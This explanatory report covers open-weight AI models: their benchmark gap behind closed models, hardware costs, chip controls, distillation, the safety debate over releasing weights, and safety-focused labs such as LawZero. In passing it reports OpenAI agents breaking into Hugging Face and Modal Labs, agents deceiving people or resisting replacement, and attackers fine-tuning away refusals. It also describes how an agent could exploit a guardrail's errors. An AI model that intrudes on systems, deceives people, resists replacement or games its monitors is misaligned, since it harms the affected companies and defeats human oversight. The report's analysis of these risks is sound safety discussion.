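Part of the disagreement probably comes from the choice of tests. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found that open models trailed closed ones by four to six months on tests with public questions, but by eight to ten months on tests with private ones. Developers can tune a model to a public test, deliberately or not, and the questions can leak into the training data. Closed models can benefit from this too, but the larger gap on private tests suggests that open models benefit more. The private figure is therefore probably a better guide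 to how far behind open models are on new problems.

All these figures are also imprecise. The average gap on Epoch's index was 8 points, but the score of Kimi K2.6, one of the best open models that spring, had an uncertainty range of almost 11 points, from below GPT-5 to slightly above the central estimate for GPT-5.5.

Lambert (2026) observed in *Open models in perpetual catch-up* that every four to six months a new open model is released and people say the gap between open and closed models has never been smaller. Comparisons made at that moment understate the gap, because closed developers often release something better soon afterwards. An average over several months is a more reliable measure than a launch-day ranking.

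### What it takes to run one

In March 2023 the Bulgarian programmer Georgi Gerganov released llama.cpp, free software that let people run Meta's first Llama model on an ordinary laptop. Ollama makes this easier by letting users download and start a model with a single command. The model then runs without an internet connection, and no text leaves the machine.

The main obstacle is memory. The computer has to hold all the weights, and the space they need is roughly:

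memory in bytes = number of parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8

Developers often train a model with 16 bits for each parameter. A user can then round each parameter to one of 16 values, which takes only 4 bits. This rounding, called quantization, usually makes the model slightly less accurate. It shrinks a 30-billion-parameter model from 60 gigabytes to 15, which fits on a high-end gaming card with some memory left for the conversation.

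| Model | Parameters | Bits per parameter | Memory for weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-sized model | 30 billion | 16 | 60 GB |
| Same model, quantized | 30 billion | 4 | 15 GB |
| GLM-5 | 744 billion | 16 | 1,488 GB |
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 4 | 1,400 GB |

The formula's results are close to the figures for real models. freeCodeCamp says GLM-5 needs roughly 1,490 gigabytes. K3's download is 1,560 gigabytes, slightly more than the formula predicts, because its 4-bit format also stores scaling factors and some parts of the model probably use more bits.

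K3 uses only 104 billion of its parameters for any one token (a piece of text, usually shorter than a word). That saves a lot of computing but no memory, because the next token may need different parameters.

Dell's page for K3 lists a server built around Nvidia's B300 chips. Eight of these chips have about 2,300 gigabytes of memory, enough for the weights and users' conversations. In late November, renting one B300 cost about $7.19 an hour, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Eight would cost about $41,000 for a 30-day month. Moonshot charged $15 per million tokens of output when it released the weights, so the same money would buy about 2.8 billion output tokens, ignoring the charge for input. A customer who needs fewer output tokens than that each month would save money by paying Moonshot or another host.

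Most people can download K3 but will probably rent it. The smaller models give ordinary users real independence, and they improve quickly. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough for consumer graphics cards matched the frontier's performance within a year.

### Training without one big data centre

Some finished models can run on a home computer, but training a new one normally requires thousands of chips in one place, because the chips exchange results after every small adjustment to the model's weights. Prime Intellect and Nous Research, two American startups, have tried to make training possible on computers that are far apart.

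Suppose several sites are training a 10-billion-parameter model together. At 16 bits per parameter, a full set of changes is 20 gigabytes and takes 160 seconds to send over a one-gigabit internet connection. If each adjustment takes 10 seconds of computing and the sites exchange changes after every one, the machines will spend 94% of their time waiting. In 2023 researchers at Google DeepMind published a method called DiLoCo, in which each site works alone for hundreds of adjustments before the sites combine their changes. With one exchange every 500 adjustments, the machines spend about 3% of their time waiting.

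Prime Intellect used a version of this method in 2024 to train INTELLECT-1, a 10-billion-parameter model, on machines on three continents. This showed that the method works, but the model was small by 2024 standards. The basic method also requires every site to have enough hardware to train a complete copy of the model, which rules out most home computers.

The startups' later work depended more on other companies. Prime Intellect built INTELLECT-3, released in November 2025, on top of a Z.ai model and trained it on 512 Nvidia chips in a single cluster. Nous Research runs a network called Psyche for training over the internet, but it started its Hermes 4 models from Meta's Llama weights. Starting from someone else's weights is sensible because it avoids the most expensive stage of training, but it leaves these projects dependent on larger companies continuing to publish their weights.

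### Chips

Moonshot, by contrast, can train a leading model from scratch, but only with chips made by other companies. The US bars Nvidia from selling its best chips to Chinese companies. Ferreira (2026), in *China's Moonshot AI reportedly used Nvidia Blackwell chips for training Kimi K3*, reports that Moonshot got around both this ban and Chinese import controls. According to Chen (2026), in *Moonshot AI reportedly eyes more Nvidia Blackwell chips for Kimi K4*, the company was looking for more of these chips soon after K3's launch to train K4, a much larger successor.

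Chinese companies could also rent Nvidia chips in other countries without importing them. A US Commerce Department rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 is meant to stop this. It requires a licence to use advanced American chips abroad to supply a Chinese company with large amounts of computing power. The Business Times reports that Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing.

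That forecast comes from unnamed people familiar with the company, and the rule had been in force for only a week. Moonshot may also find other suppliers or get more out of the chips it has. But Faisal (2026), in *US Chip Curbs Are Stalling China's Next AI Models*, reports that the company is unusually exposed to the rule because it rents the computing power it trains on and prefers overseas providers. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, warns that Chinese models could end up as much as nine months behind their competitors. Since the best open models are Chinese, the gap between open and closed models would probably widen too.

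Chinese chips are a partial alternative to Nvidia's. DeepSeek can run its finished models on Huawei's Ascend chips, but running a model is easier than training one, which requires thousands of chips to work together for weeks without failing. The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that DeepSeek had tried to train a model on Huawei's chips but went back to Nvidia's after repeated technical problems.

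Huawei can't make as many advanced chips as Chinese developers want, partly because the US and its allies restrict sales of the best chipmaking equipment to China. A Chinese developer that switches from Nvidia to Huawei still depends on one dominant supplier, although US export rules can't block Huawei's sales to it.

### Learning from closed models

Many open models also depend on closed ones through distillation. A developer sends a closed model a huge number of questions and trains its own model to imitate the answers. This is much cheaper than discovering how to produce such good answers independently. Distillation can be legitimate. Solar Open 2's developers, for example, trained twelve specialist models and then distilled them into one. American companies object when a rival distills their models without permission.

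Kratsios offered no public proof that Moonshot did this to Fable, and the timing suggests that Fable contributed only part of K3's ability. Fable 5 came out in June and K3 in mid-July, so Moonshot had less than seven weeks to use Fable. That is enough time to improve a model in the last stage of training, but far too little to build one of K3's size. Moonshot could have used older American models for longer.

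The Decoder thinks K3's poor results at hacking lend some support to the accusation. K3 may have done poorly because it was trained on answers from Fable and Sol, which refuse many requests about hacking. But Moonshot may instead have put little effort into that skill.

Better evidence of dependence came in November from Z.ai, a Beijing developer. It had planned to release GLM-5.5, a model with roughly 3 trillion parameters, that month but missed the date. One person familiar with the matter told Reuters, in a report carried by The Business Times, that this was partly because American companies had become better at blocking distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers. If that is true, Z.ai's schedule depended partly on access to its American competitors' models.

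Z.ai instead released GLM-5.4, a smaller model that builds on an existing one with 750 billion parameters. The company says a new design lets it match models three or four times as large. If independent tests confirm this, the restrictions will have delayed Z.ai's largest model but pushed the company towards one that more people can afford to run.

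## Does releasing model weights make AI safer or more dangerous?

Whether releasing model weights makes AI safer or more dangerous depends on what the model can do and whether defenders can use it as quickly as attackers. Researchers have found little evidence that open language models have so far made cyberattacks or biological attacks much more likely, although open image generators have clearly caused harm. Most of the argument in 2026 is about more capable models and the fact that releasing weights can't be undone.

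### The companies' letter

Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) is an open letter that 25 companies and organisations published on 24 July, eight days after Moonshot launched Kimi K3. They asked American policymakers to fund more computing power for startups and researchers, invest in shared data and tests, and avoid "premature restrictions" on open models. The Trump administration had reportedly considered restricting Americans' access to Chinese open models, according to CyberScoop's *Microsoft, tech companies throw weight behind spread of open-source AI*.

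OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were not among the first signatories, according to The Next Web's *The AI giants just broke with OpenAI and Anthropic on open weights*. But Xinhua's *Tech companies, organizations urge U.S. support for open-weight AI models* (2026) already counted 32 signatories that day, including OpenAI. Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026) put the number at 235 on 2 August. EconoTimes' *Technology Coalition Urges U.S. to Avoid Premature Open-Weight AI Limits* (2026) reports that Microsoft had more than 270 a day later. Microsoft has since closed the list, which includes Google and Amazon but not Anthropic.

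The signers argue that when outsiders can examine a model, more people will find its flaws and develop safeguards. They compare this with open-source software, which now supports most of the internet. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, agree that some alignment research needs the weights and that testers can attack an open model with the same tools a criminal would use. Concordia AI, an AI safety organisation, and Z.ai wrote the guide together.

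The comparison with software is weaker when it comes to repairs. Someone who runs a website wants the latest security fix and will usually install it, but a person who wants to misuse a model will keep the old copy.

The signers also say that attackers already use advanced AI, so defenders need models of comparable ability. That is hard to dispute, but defenders can also pay for a closed model of that ability.

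They argue that competition lowers prices and keeps AI's benefits from ending up in a few hands. This argument is more about who has power over AI than about whether a particular model is dangerous.

Finally, they warn that closed models can fail in ways outsiders can't detect, and that if society relies on only a few of them, each becomes a single point of failure. For example, OpenAI's agents had just broken into Hugging Face. Axios reports that they had also broken into a second company, Modal Labs. Hugging Face and Modal Labs both signed the letter.

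Governments can also cut off access to a closed model. In June, after customers lost access to Anthropic's Fable 5 overnight, the security researcher Niels Provos argued, according to the website Noqta, that nobody can revoke open weights by political order.

But open models can be single points of failure too. Tse and colleagues warn that if thousands of products use the same open model, they share its flaws, and the developer can't make anyone install an update. Customers are better protected if they can choose from several good models, some of which can be closed.

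The signers admit that open weights carry "real and distinct risks". Developers lose control of weights once they release them, and modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. The signers still think prohibition is the wrong response, but they don't explain what anyone should do if a model turns out to be too dangerous a month after its release. The permanence that Provos values worries critics such as thezvi, whose *AI #179 Part 2* includes a section titled "Open Weights Frontier Models Are Unsafe And Nothing Can Fix This".

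### Amodei's reply

Some people had accused Anthropic of wanting a ban on open models to protect its business. Dario Amodei replied in a statement for Anthropic on 27 July that the company "has never advocated for a ban on open-weights models". He called open models without dangerous capabilities a public good.

He most fears that an authoritarian government will build more powerful AI than the United States and use it for permanent military superiority or extreme repression. This fear applies whether or not weights are public, since the most dangerous model might be one that a company trains in secret for the Chinese army.

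He also worries about cyberattacks, biological attacks and misaligned models. Open models may be riskier because nobody can monitor their use or withdraw them. But banning American businesses from using Chinese models wouldn't help, since legitimate businesses are unlikely to be planning such attacks.

Amodei proposed three measures instead:

- The United States should sell no powerful chips or chipmaking equipment to China, and should stop smuggling.
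- It should act against industrial-scale distillation.
- All sufficiently capable models, open or closed, should have to pass through safety testing before release.

Amodei's position on distillation is closer to the letter's than it may sound. The signers defend distillation as a normal technique but accept targeted legal action against "unlawful efforts to extract value from closed models". Amodei agrees with that approach, though he and the signers could still disagree about which cases are unlawful.

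Amodei's measures would affect open models a great deal without banning any. The best open models are Chinese, and their developers rely on American chips and probably on distillation. Someone who mainly wants good open models to exist therefore has reason to object to his plan, even though the accusation that he wants a ban is wrong.

Mandatory testing would also restrict open models more than closed ones. If a test shows that a model can help with a serious cyberattack, a company with a closed model can add filters, watch for suspicious customers and release it anyway. The developer of an open model has to assume that someone will remove the filters. Tse and colleagues similarly conclude that developers of open models should set more cautious limits on dangerous capabilities. Notably, Z.ai, which is known for publishing weights, put its name to this conclusion.

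### Why biology may favour attackers

Amodei rejects the assumption that giving everyone a capability helps defenders more than attackers. His main example is biology, where he worries that a sufficiently capable model could help someone quickly turn a virus into a pandemic weapon with widely available materials. Defenders would then have to develop, test, manufacture and distribute a vaccine, which he expects to take years. He considers Operation Warp Speed, the American programme that hurried Covid-19 vaccines into use, a best case.

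Defenders can respond faster to software attacks than to biological ones, because a programmer can write a fix once and send it to millions of computers the same day. A better AI model might speed up vaccine design, but factories still have to make the doses. If attackers and defenders get the model at the same time, an attacker could finish a biological weapon long before the defenders have enough vaccine.

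An attacker still needs laboratory skills and materials, which a model can't provide. Defenders can also prepare, for example by checking orders for synthetic DNA. These are reasons to think an attack would be harder than the argument implies, but they don't speed up a vaccine campaign.

Amodei wants rigorous testing before release to settle such questions, but testing can answer only part of this one. By testing a model, evaluators can measure how much it helps someone plan an attack, but not how quickly a health service could respond.

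### Marginal risk

People usually judge a release by its marginal risk, the harm it adds beyond what existing models and tools make possible. A chatbot that describes a dangerous virus adds little risk if the same description is on Wikipedia.

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, turned this idea into a framework for open models. An analyst has to:

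1. Describe the threat, including who the attackers are and what resources they have.
2. Work out how much of this harm happens without open models.
3. List the defences that already exist.
4. Look for evidence of what open models add.
5. Ask how easily new defences could deal with the addition.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

They checked seven earlier studies of misuse against these steps and found six incomplete. The studies often showed that a model could do something harmful but didn't compare it with the alternatives. The researchers say this doesn't show that the models were safe.

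They then worked through two cases. They judged the marginal risk low for programs that automatically search software for flaws, partly because such tools help defenders more than attackers, as Kapoor and Narayanan still argue. The marginal risk seemed considerable to them for sexual images made of people without their consent. Anyone can adapt an open image generator to produce pictures of a specific person, and many such models run on a phone or laptop. Withholding the next image generator would do little to prevent this, because the old ones are still available.

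Kapoor and colleagues rated the hacking risk as low on the assumption that defenders would keep their better access to the best tools, and that improving models would not drastically change the balance between attack and defence. In early 2024 they knew of no evidence that criminals had used open models to find software flaws automatically. AI has since become much better at finding flaws, so those assumptions need rechecking with every important release.

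### What newer studies add

In 2025, before releasing the open-weight model gpt-oss, OpenAI staff tried to measure the worst that someone could do with it. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) assumed an attacker with technical skill and a computing budget in the millions of dollars. They rewarded the model for complying with harmful requests until it almost never refused. Then they trained it further on biology, with access to a web browser, and on hacking challenges.

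After extra training, gpt-oss was still weaker overall than OpenAI's closed model o3. On outside biology tests, it scored roughly 3 to 5 points above DeepSeek's best open model of the time. The team concluded that gpt-oss might add slightly to what open models could do in biology, and OpenAI released it. The team hadn't given the rival models the same extra training, so it may have overstated the difference. But OpenAI was judging its own product, and an outside team with different training methods might have made the model more capable.

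The experiment also showed that the usual safeguards offer little protection once the weights are public. Many developers report how often a model refuses harmful requests, but a determined attacker will train the refusals away, as Wallace and colleagues did, without making the model noticeably less capable.

They had less information about a more promising safeguard, leaving dangerous material out of the training data. OpenAI had roughly halved some of the biology data for gpt-oss, yet the model did about as well in biology as o4-mini, a closed model trained on the full amount. Halving the data apparently wasn't enough, but removing nearly all of it might work.

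Assessing only the marginal risk of each release can miss a large increase in risk over many releases. Suppose each new open model scores 3 points higher than the last on a test of dangerous knowledge, and each developer compares its model only with the best one already available. After ten releases, the score has risen by 30 points, although every developer could truthfully report a small marginal risk. A regulator could avoid this problem by also comparing each model with a fixed baseline, or by setting an absolute limit.

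The studies from 2026 haven't settled how much danger open weights add. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) still calls the extra risk compared with closed models unclear. Tse and colleagues think the danger of misuse of the largest open models comes mostly from well-resourced groups, because running and adapting these models takes expertise and expensive hardware. That is somewhat reassuring, but attackers can rent the hardware, and smaller models tend to catch up within about a year.

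Their guide leaves out the danger of AI escaping human control, on the grounds that there is "no substantial evidence" that open release makes it worse. That may be right, since a model could escape control inside the company that built it. But if an open model misbehaves, nobody can switch off every copy, as a company could with a closed model.

### How the verdict can flip

People who agree about a model's abilities can still disagree about its release, as a simple calculation with invented numbers shows. Suppose attackers make 1,000 attempts a year and 10% succeed. A new open model would let them make 1,500 attempts, but it would also help defenders block more of them.

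| Invented scenario | Attempts per year | Success rate | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| No release | 1,000 | 10% | 100 |
| Release, defenders gain more | 1,500 | 5% | 75 |
| Release, attackers gain more | 1,500 | 8% | 120 |

The last two rows have the same model and the same number of attempts, and differ only in how well defenders use the model. The release prevents 25 successful attacks in the row where defenders use it better, and causes 20 more in the other.

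If a release raises the number of attempted attacks by a fraction *a* and lowers their success rate by a fraction *d*, it reduces successful attacks when (1 + *a*)(1 − *d*) is less than 1. With 50% more attempts, defenders must cut the success rate by more than a third, for example from 10% to below 6.7%. If an equally good open model already exists, both *a* and *d* will be close to zero, and the release will barely change the number of successful attacks.

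How quickly defenders adapt also matters. Suppose they eventually cut the success rate to 5%, but need a year to do it. The release then causes 50 extra successful attacks in the first year and prevents 25 in each year after that, so it breaks even at the end of the third year. That delay might be acceptable for credit card fraud, but not for an engineered pandemic, where a single successful attack could kill millions of people before the defence was ready.

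### The PHP flaws

A case from October 2026 shows what AI can do for defenders. On 21 October the maintainers of PHP, a programming language that powers about 70% of websites, released emergency fixes for two flaws that could let an attacker run code on a server without logging in. At least one of a group of related flaws affected every version from the past decade, according to *PHP2Shell* (Tzadik, Tamari and colleagues, 2026), an account by one of the teams that found them.

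Both teams that found the flaws used closed models. The security firm Calif found the first flaw in August with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, during an audit that OpenAI paid for. Google's security company Wiz found the flaws independently some weeks later, using the same model and Google's Gemini 4 Argon (Constantin, 2026, *PHP2Shell*).

This supports the Open Weights signers' claim that defenders need very capable models, but not their conclusion that the weights must be public. OpenAI also argues for wide access but keeps its weights private. It writes in its description of the Daybreak security programme that defensive capabilities "should not be concentrated in the hands of a few", and it has committed $1 billion to subsidised access. The drawback is that OpenAI decides who counts as a defender and can change its mind.

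The case also shows why a head start is useful. The fix took about ten weeks. It changed around 200 files and added more than 10,000 lines of code, according to *PHP2Shell* (Pearlman, 2026). If open models were at least six months behind in hacking, as Epoch AI estimated, the maintainers had time to finish before an open model as good as Sol was likely to exist.

That head start applied only to attackers who rely on open models. Calif had used only generally available models, so a criminal with an account might have tried the same thing and hoped OpenAI wouldn't notice. Calif also thought knowing PHP's history had mattered more than the model, which suggests that an expert with a weaker open model might have succeeded too.

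People still wasted part of the advantage. Details leaked before the release, Calif accidentally published a video of a working attack, and another company published software containing the fix six hours early. Anyone can study a fix to work out what it repairs, then attack computers that don't have it yet. Even so, SC Media UK reported in *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* (October 2026) that by 26 October attackers had succeeded only against a researcher's deliberately vulnerable decoy servers.

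Finding software flaws is becoming easier than checking and fixing them. In June, engineers using another OpenAI model found hundreds of bugs across 19 open-source projects in one week, according to Trail of Bits' *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026). The projects' maintainers, both volunteers and staff, then had to separate real flaws from plausible false alarms. An attacker needs only one real flaw that nobody has fixed. Publishing a strong model would help both sides search, but defenders would have to do most of the extra work. Funding maintainers might therefore improve security more than either releasing or withholding the weights.

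### The dispute over cryptography

The same problem arises with research results in cryptography, the mathematics that keeps messages and payments secret. In early December 2026 The New York Times reported that the US National Security Agency had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research and leave further work to a small team coordinating with the agency (summarised by Digg in *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research*, December 2026). The companies had told the government about weaknesses they had found.

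In their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (December 2026), the two companies wrote that the cryptographic weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public. They had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks, but they announced no pause.

The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser supports careful disclosure but opposes slowing the research. In *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* (December 2026), she argues that no one can assume such discoveries will stay inside one country or a few labs. If that is right, a pause would mostly delay the people looking for replacements.

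Her position is easier to defend than either full publication or a pause. Organisations can take years to replace an encryption method, and an attacker who has recorded encrypted messages can read them once the method is broken. Publishing a working attack immediately could therefore do lasting damage. But engineers can't replace a method if nobody tells them it is weak, so careful disclosure means warning them first and publishing the details later.

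Privately warning engineers about a security flaw works only while the people who find it are willing to wait. OpenAI and Anthropic can restrict their findings and change what their models will help with, but someone who makes the same discovery with a downloaded model doesn't need anyone's permission. As open models improve, engineers will have less time between a private warning and a public attack.

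### Can someone support both July letters?

Four days after the companies published the Open Weights letter, employees of several of them published *Pacing the Frontier*, the request for tools to slow AI development.

| | Open Weights | Pacing the Frontier |
|---|---|---|
| Published | 24 July 2026 | 28 July 2026 |
| Signers | More than 270 companies and organisations | More than 1,300 employees |
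| What they want from the US government | Investment in open AI and no premature restrictions | Support for an international effort to build tools for pacing |
| What they fear | A few companies controlling AI | AI research speeding up beyond anyone's control |

Microsoft, Google, Meta, Amazon and OpenAI signed the first letter as companies. Hundreds of employees of OpenAI, Google and Meta signed the second. OpenAI also supported the second letter, as did Anthropic, which had not supported the first. The employees who signed weren't necessarily disagreeing with their employers, since nobody had polled them on open weights.

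The requests are compatible for most models. A government could help startups build on modest open models while it prepares to limit the training of the most advanced ones. The Open Weights signers expect customers to use efficient, specialised models for most tasks and save the most powerful ones for "genuine frontier problems". Both groups would also benefit from better tests. Outside researchers could use open models to study alignment during a slowdown, when that research would be most useful.

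Open release becomes a problem with the most capable models. The Open Weights signers want to keep "the frontier plural", with many organisations building advanced AI. Every additional developer at the frontier is another party that has to join an agreement and accept inspections. The signers also defend distillation, which helps followers catch up cheaply and so shortens the lead that a cautious company could use to work on safety.

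A slowdown could bind open developers only until they publish a model's weights. Training a model like Kimi K3 requires many chips, so inspectors could watch Moonshot's data centres much as they would watch OpenAI's, if China agreed. A treaty could also require developers to test models before publishing the weights. After publication, anyone anywhere could continue training the model or run it as a research assistant on rented servers, and inspectors would not know which sites to visit.

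Limiting computing power would not solve this. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) points out that even under a cap, better training data and methods would continue to improve models. Closed models would also keep improving, but inspectors can ask their developers what they are doing.

Pearlman concludes that pacing is "a brake pedal that only controls a few cars". He is right that a slowdown can't recall models that already exist, but it could still affect future ones. Open developers often learn from closed models by distilling them and copying their methods, so slower progress at the frontier would probably slow open developers too. How much is uncertain, since they would also have more time to catch up.

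The companies and the employees disagree most sharply about timing. The companies want protections "tied to real and demonstrated harms", while the employees want tools ready before anyone needs them. If a developer publishes a model that can automate AI research, a government that waits for harm will be too late to keep the model from spreading. But restricting it in advance would mean acting on a forecast, and forecasts about AI are often wrong. Amodei's mandatory tests could reduce the disagreement if the companies accepted a dangerous test result as a demonstrated harm, but their letter doesn't commit them to that.

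## Can people who fear AI make it safer by building their own?

Several leading AI companies exist because their founders feared what someone else would do with AI. OpenAI's founders wanted an alternative to Google. Some of OpenAI's staff then left to start Anthropic, and OpenAI's chief scientist later left to start Safe Superintelligence. These companies have spread some useful safety practices, but they have added competitors to a race their founders say they fear. Yoshua Bengio's nonprofit, LawZero, is trying to build an AI with no goals of its own.

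### One lab after another

In 2014 Google bought DeepMind, then probably the most ambitious AI lab. The next year Sam Altman wrote to Elon Musk that almost certainly nothing could stop humanity from developing AI, so it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". Musk's later lawsuit made the email public. In December 2015 Altman, Musk, Ilya Sutskever, Greg Brockman and others announced OpenAI, a nonprofit that would share its research and owe nothing to investors.

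Training large models soon cost more than donors would give. OpenAI set up a commercial arm in 2019 and took $1 billion from Microsoft. OpenAI's nonprofit foundation controls that arm, which is now a public benefit corporation (a company that must weigh a public purpose alongside profit). ArcaMax reports that Musk had given tens of millions of dollars expecting OpenAI to stay a nonprofit.

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing with, and start helping, any safety-conscious project that shared its values and came close to building AGI first. It has not done this for Anthropic or anyone else. OpenAI alone decides whether a rival qualifies, so the promise never constrained it much.

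Dario Amodei led research at OpenAI while it built GPT-3. He, his sister Daniela and several colleagues left and founded Anthropic in 2021. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, recalls that people used to talk as if building AI carried a fixed chance of disaster. He thought developers could change the odds by training models carefully, looking inside them and holding them back when something seemed wrong. He also wanted a "Race to the Top", in which a successful company's safety practices pressed its rivals to match them. Anthropic now competes with OpenAI and Google for the best model, and its shares began trading in November 2026.

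Sutskever left OpenAI in May 2024, six months after he helped remove Altman as chief executive and then supported his return. In June he founded Safe Superintelligence with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy. They planned to build one product, a safe superintelligence, and sell nothing before it was ready, so that they would not be under commercial pressure to rush. Investors valued the company at $32 billion in April 2025, though it had no product. Gross left for Meta that summer. In November 2025 Sutskever said he might release AI gradually after all, partly because people find it hard to prepare for something they have never seen. That is a sensible reason, but it weakens the original argument for working in isolation. The company has also said very little about how it would make a superintelligence safe, so outsiders can't judge whether its plan is better than anyone else's.

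### LawZero's Scientist AI

Bengio launched LawZero in Montreal in June 2025 with about $30 million from donors. He was worried by experiments in which AI agents deceived people or tried to avoid being replaced. He thinks these problems arise because companies train a model first to imitate people, who have goals, and then to win approval or complete tasks.

Bengio and twelve colleagues described their alternative in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). They reason that an AI can be a dangerous agent only if it has intelligence, ways to act on the world, and goals. Their proposed system, Scientist AI, would be intelligent but have no goals, and it would output only explanations and probabilities. Bengio compares it to a psychologist who can study a sociopath without behaving like one.

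The system has two parts. A *world model* proposes theories that could explain the available data, and an *inference machine* uses those theories to answer questions. Each theory gets a weight according to Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating beliefs on evidence:

weight of a theory ∝ how plausible it was beforehand × how well it predicts the data

Simpler theories start with a higher plausibility. The system then answers a question by averaging the theories' predictions, weighted by plausibility. If two theories fit the data equally well but predict different answers, the system should report that it is uncertain.

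No computer could check every possible theory, so Bengio and colleagues would train neural networks to approximate the calculation. One method they suggest is the generative flow network, which learns to produce many answers, each in proportion to its score. It would propose a theory with a 10% weight about a tenth of the time. Ordinary reinforcement learning teaches a network to find the answer with the highest score, which could mean discarding that theory. The networks could also train on imaginary cases generated by the world model, which would give them far more examples than people have recorded.

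The training also has to separate what people write from what is true. A language model trained on many websites containing the sentence "this drug is safe" learns to write the same thing. A Scientist AI would consider possible reasons why the sentence was written, such as that the drug may be safe or that the manufacturer may have wanted to sell it.

In principle, the data and the starting assumptions determine exactly one correct probability for each question. Bengio and colleagues think this prevents the AI from choosing answers that serve a hidden purpose. More computing power should also bring the networks closer to the correct probabilities, whereas it makes a misaligned agent more dangerous.

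### How it would check other AIs

Scientists could use such a system to develop theories and choose experiments. LawZero also wants to use it as a guardrail for ordinary AI agents. Before an agent acts, the guardrail would estimate the probability that the action would cause serious harm, and block the action if that probability was above a limit.

Suppose an agent wants to delete a folder of old files from a hospital's computers. The numbers here are invented:

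| Theory | Weight | Chance of serious harm | Weight × chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| The files are spare copies | 90% | 0.1% | 0.09% |
| Some of the files have no other copy | 8% | 5% | 0.40% |
| A medical system still uses the files | 2% | 90% | 1.80% |
| **Total** | 100% | | **2.29%** |

With a limit of 1%, the guardrail blocks the deletion. A system that used only the most likely theory would have estimated the risk at 0.1% and allowed it.

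Averaging can still understate the danger if the true theory has a small weight. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024), by Bengio and others, studies more cautious rules that look for a plausible theory under which the action is dangerous. A rule that used the worst theory with a weight of at least 1% would put the risk here at 90%. It would also block a lot of harmless work, because someone can usually think of a theory with a 1% weight in which things go badly.

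### Would it work?

Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that a good predictor is easy to turn into an agent. Someone could ask it which action is most likely to achieve a goal, carry out the action, report the result and ask again. Even if a Scientist AI never tried to take over the world on its own, its owner might use it to do so, so LawZero would still need to strictly control who can use it.

The guarantee of a single correct answer also applies only to the ideal calculation, not to the neural network that approximates it. An agent trying to get past the guardrail could look for the approximation's mistakes. If the guardrail misses 1% of harmful actions and the agent tries 200 of them, the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87%. That assumes people let the agent continue after each blocked attempt. If they shut it down after the first, the chance is about 1%.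 Much of the safety would depend on how people respond to a blocked action, and a company with a deadline may be tempted to raise the limit rather than shut the agent down.

A more basic doubt is whether an AI can be very good at working things out without pursuing goals. Like a scientist, an AI searching for theories has to choose which ideas to pursue. Bengio and colleagues propose choosing experiments by calculating how much information each is likely to provide, which is itself a limited goal. Whether that goal would stay limited in a very capable system is an open question, and most of the published case for Scientist AI is theoretical.

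Predictions can also change what they predict. If a trusted AI forecasts a run on a bank, customers may withdraw their money and make the forecast true. An AI that learned to prefer such forecasts would be influencing events to improve its accuracy. Its developers can ask it to predict what would happen if nobody read the forecast, but that forecast is less useful to someone who intends to act on it.

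LawZero also needs outside funding. Bengio told the *Guardian* that a guardrail has to be at least as smart as the agent it monitors, and that LawZero's first aim was to demonstrate the method so that governments, donors or AI companies would pay for a larger version. Because LawZero doesn't sell agents, it adds little to the race, but it also has no product to finance a frontier model, so its success probably depends on persuading the companies it was set up to improve on.

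### A different design for a different reason

Yann LeCun is also building an alternative to today's AI, though he has long dismissed the idea that AI threatens humanity's existence. He thinks language models won't lead to human-level intelligence, so he left Meta at the end of 2025 to start Advanced Machine Intelligence, a Paris-based company that raised about $1 billion in March 2026.

One of his arguments is that a language model writes one token at a time and can go wrong at each. If the chance of a fatal mistake is *e* per token, an answer of *n* tokens is correct with probability (1 − *e*)ⁿ. With one mistake per thousand tokens, a 1,000-token answer would be right only 37% of the time. This calculation assumes that a model can't notice and repair its mistakes. The long mathematical proofs that AI produced in late 2026 are strong evidence that models can, at least where checking is easy.

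His other argument has held up better. People learn how objects move and break by watching and touching them, and text contains little of this. LeCun's design, the joint embedding predictive architecture, learns from video by hiding part of the picture and predicting a summary of what is missing. Because it predicts a summary rather than every pixel, it can ignore unneeded details, such as the position of each leaf on a tree. A robot could use such a model to predict the results of several actions and choose the one that best meets its goal.

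LeCun would build safety rules into those objectives. His approach is nearly the opposite of Bengio's, because Bengio wants to avoid building agents that understand the physical world and plan to achieve objectives. If LeCun is right about language models, people who expect them to become superhuman soon are worrying too early, but they will have a new reason to worry if his own design works.

### Defensive acceleration

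Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, has put the probability of AI catastrophe at around 10%. He distrusts plans that leave powerful AI to one company or government. In his essay *My techno-optimism* (2023), he proposed "d/acc", where the *d* stands for defensive, decentralised or differential. Its supporters try to speed up technologies that protect people without giving anyone power over others.

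Many of these technologies are not AI models. Better ventilation and air filters would slow an engineered virus as well as a natural one. Secure chips and mathematically verified software would give AI hackers fewer weaknesses to exploit. Buterin also likes Community Notes, the system on X that attaches a correction to a post when people who usually disagree find the correction helpful. In January 2026 he set aside about $45 million worth of Ethereum's currency for open and verifiable software and hardware.

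This avoids the main problem with starting another AI lab, because an air filter doesn't make anyone else build a model faster. But fitting out a country's schools and hospitals with filters takes years, and they wouldn't help against an AI that had already taken control of the institutions meant to stop it.

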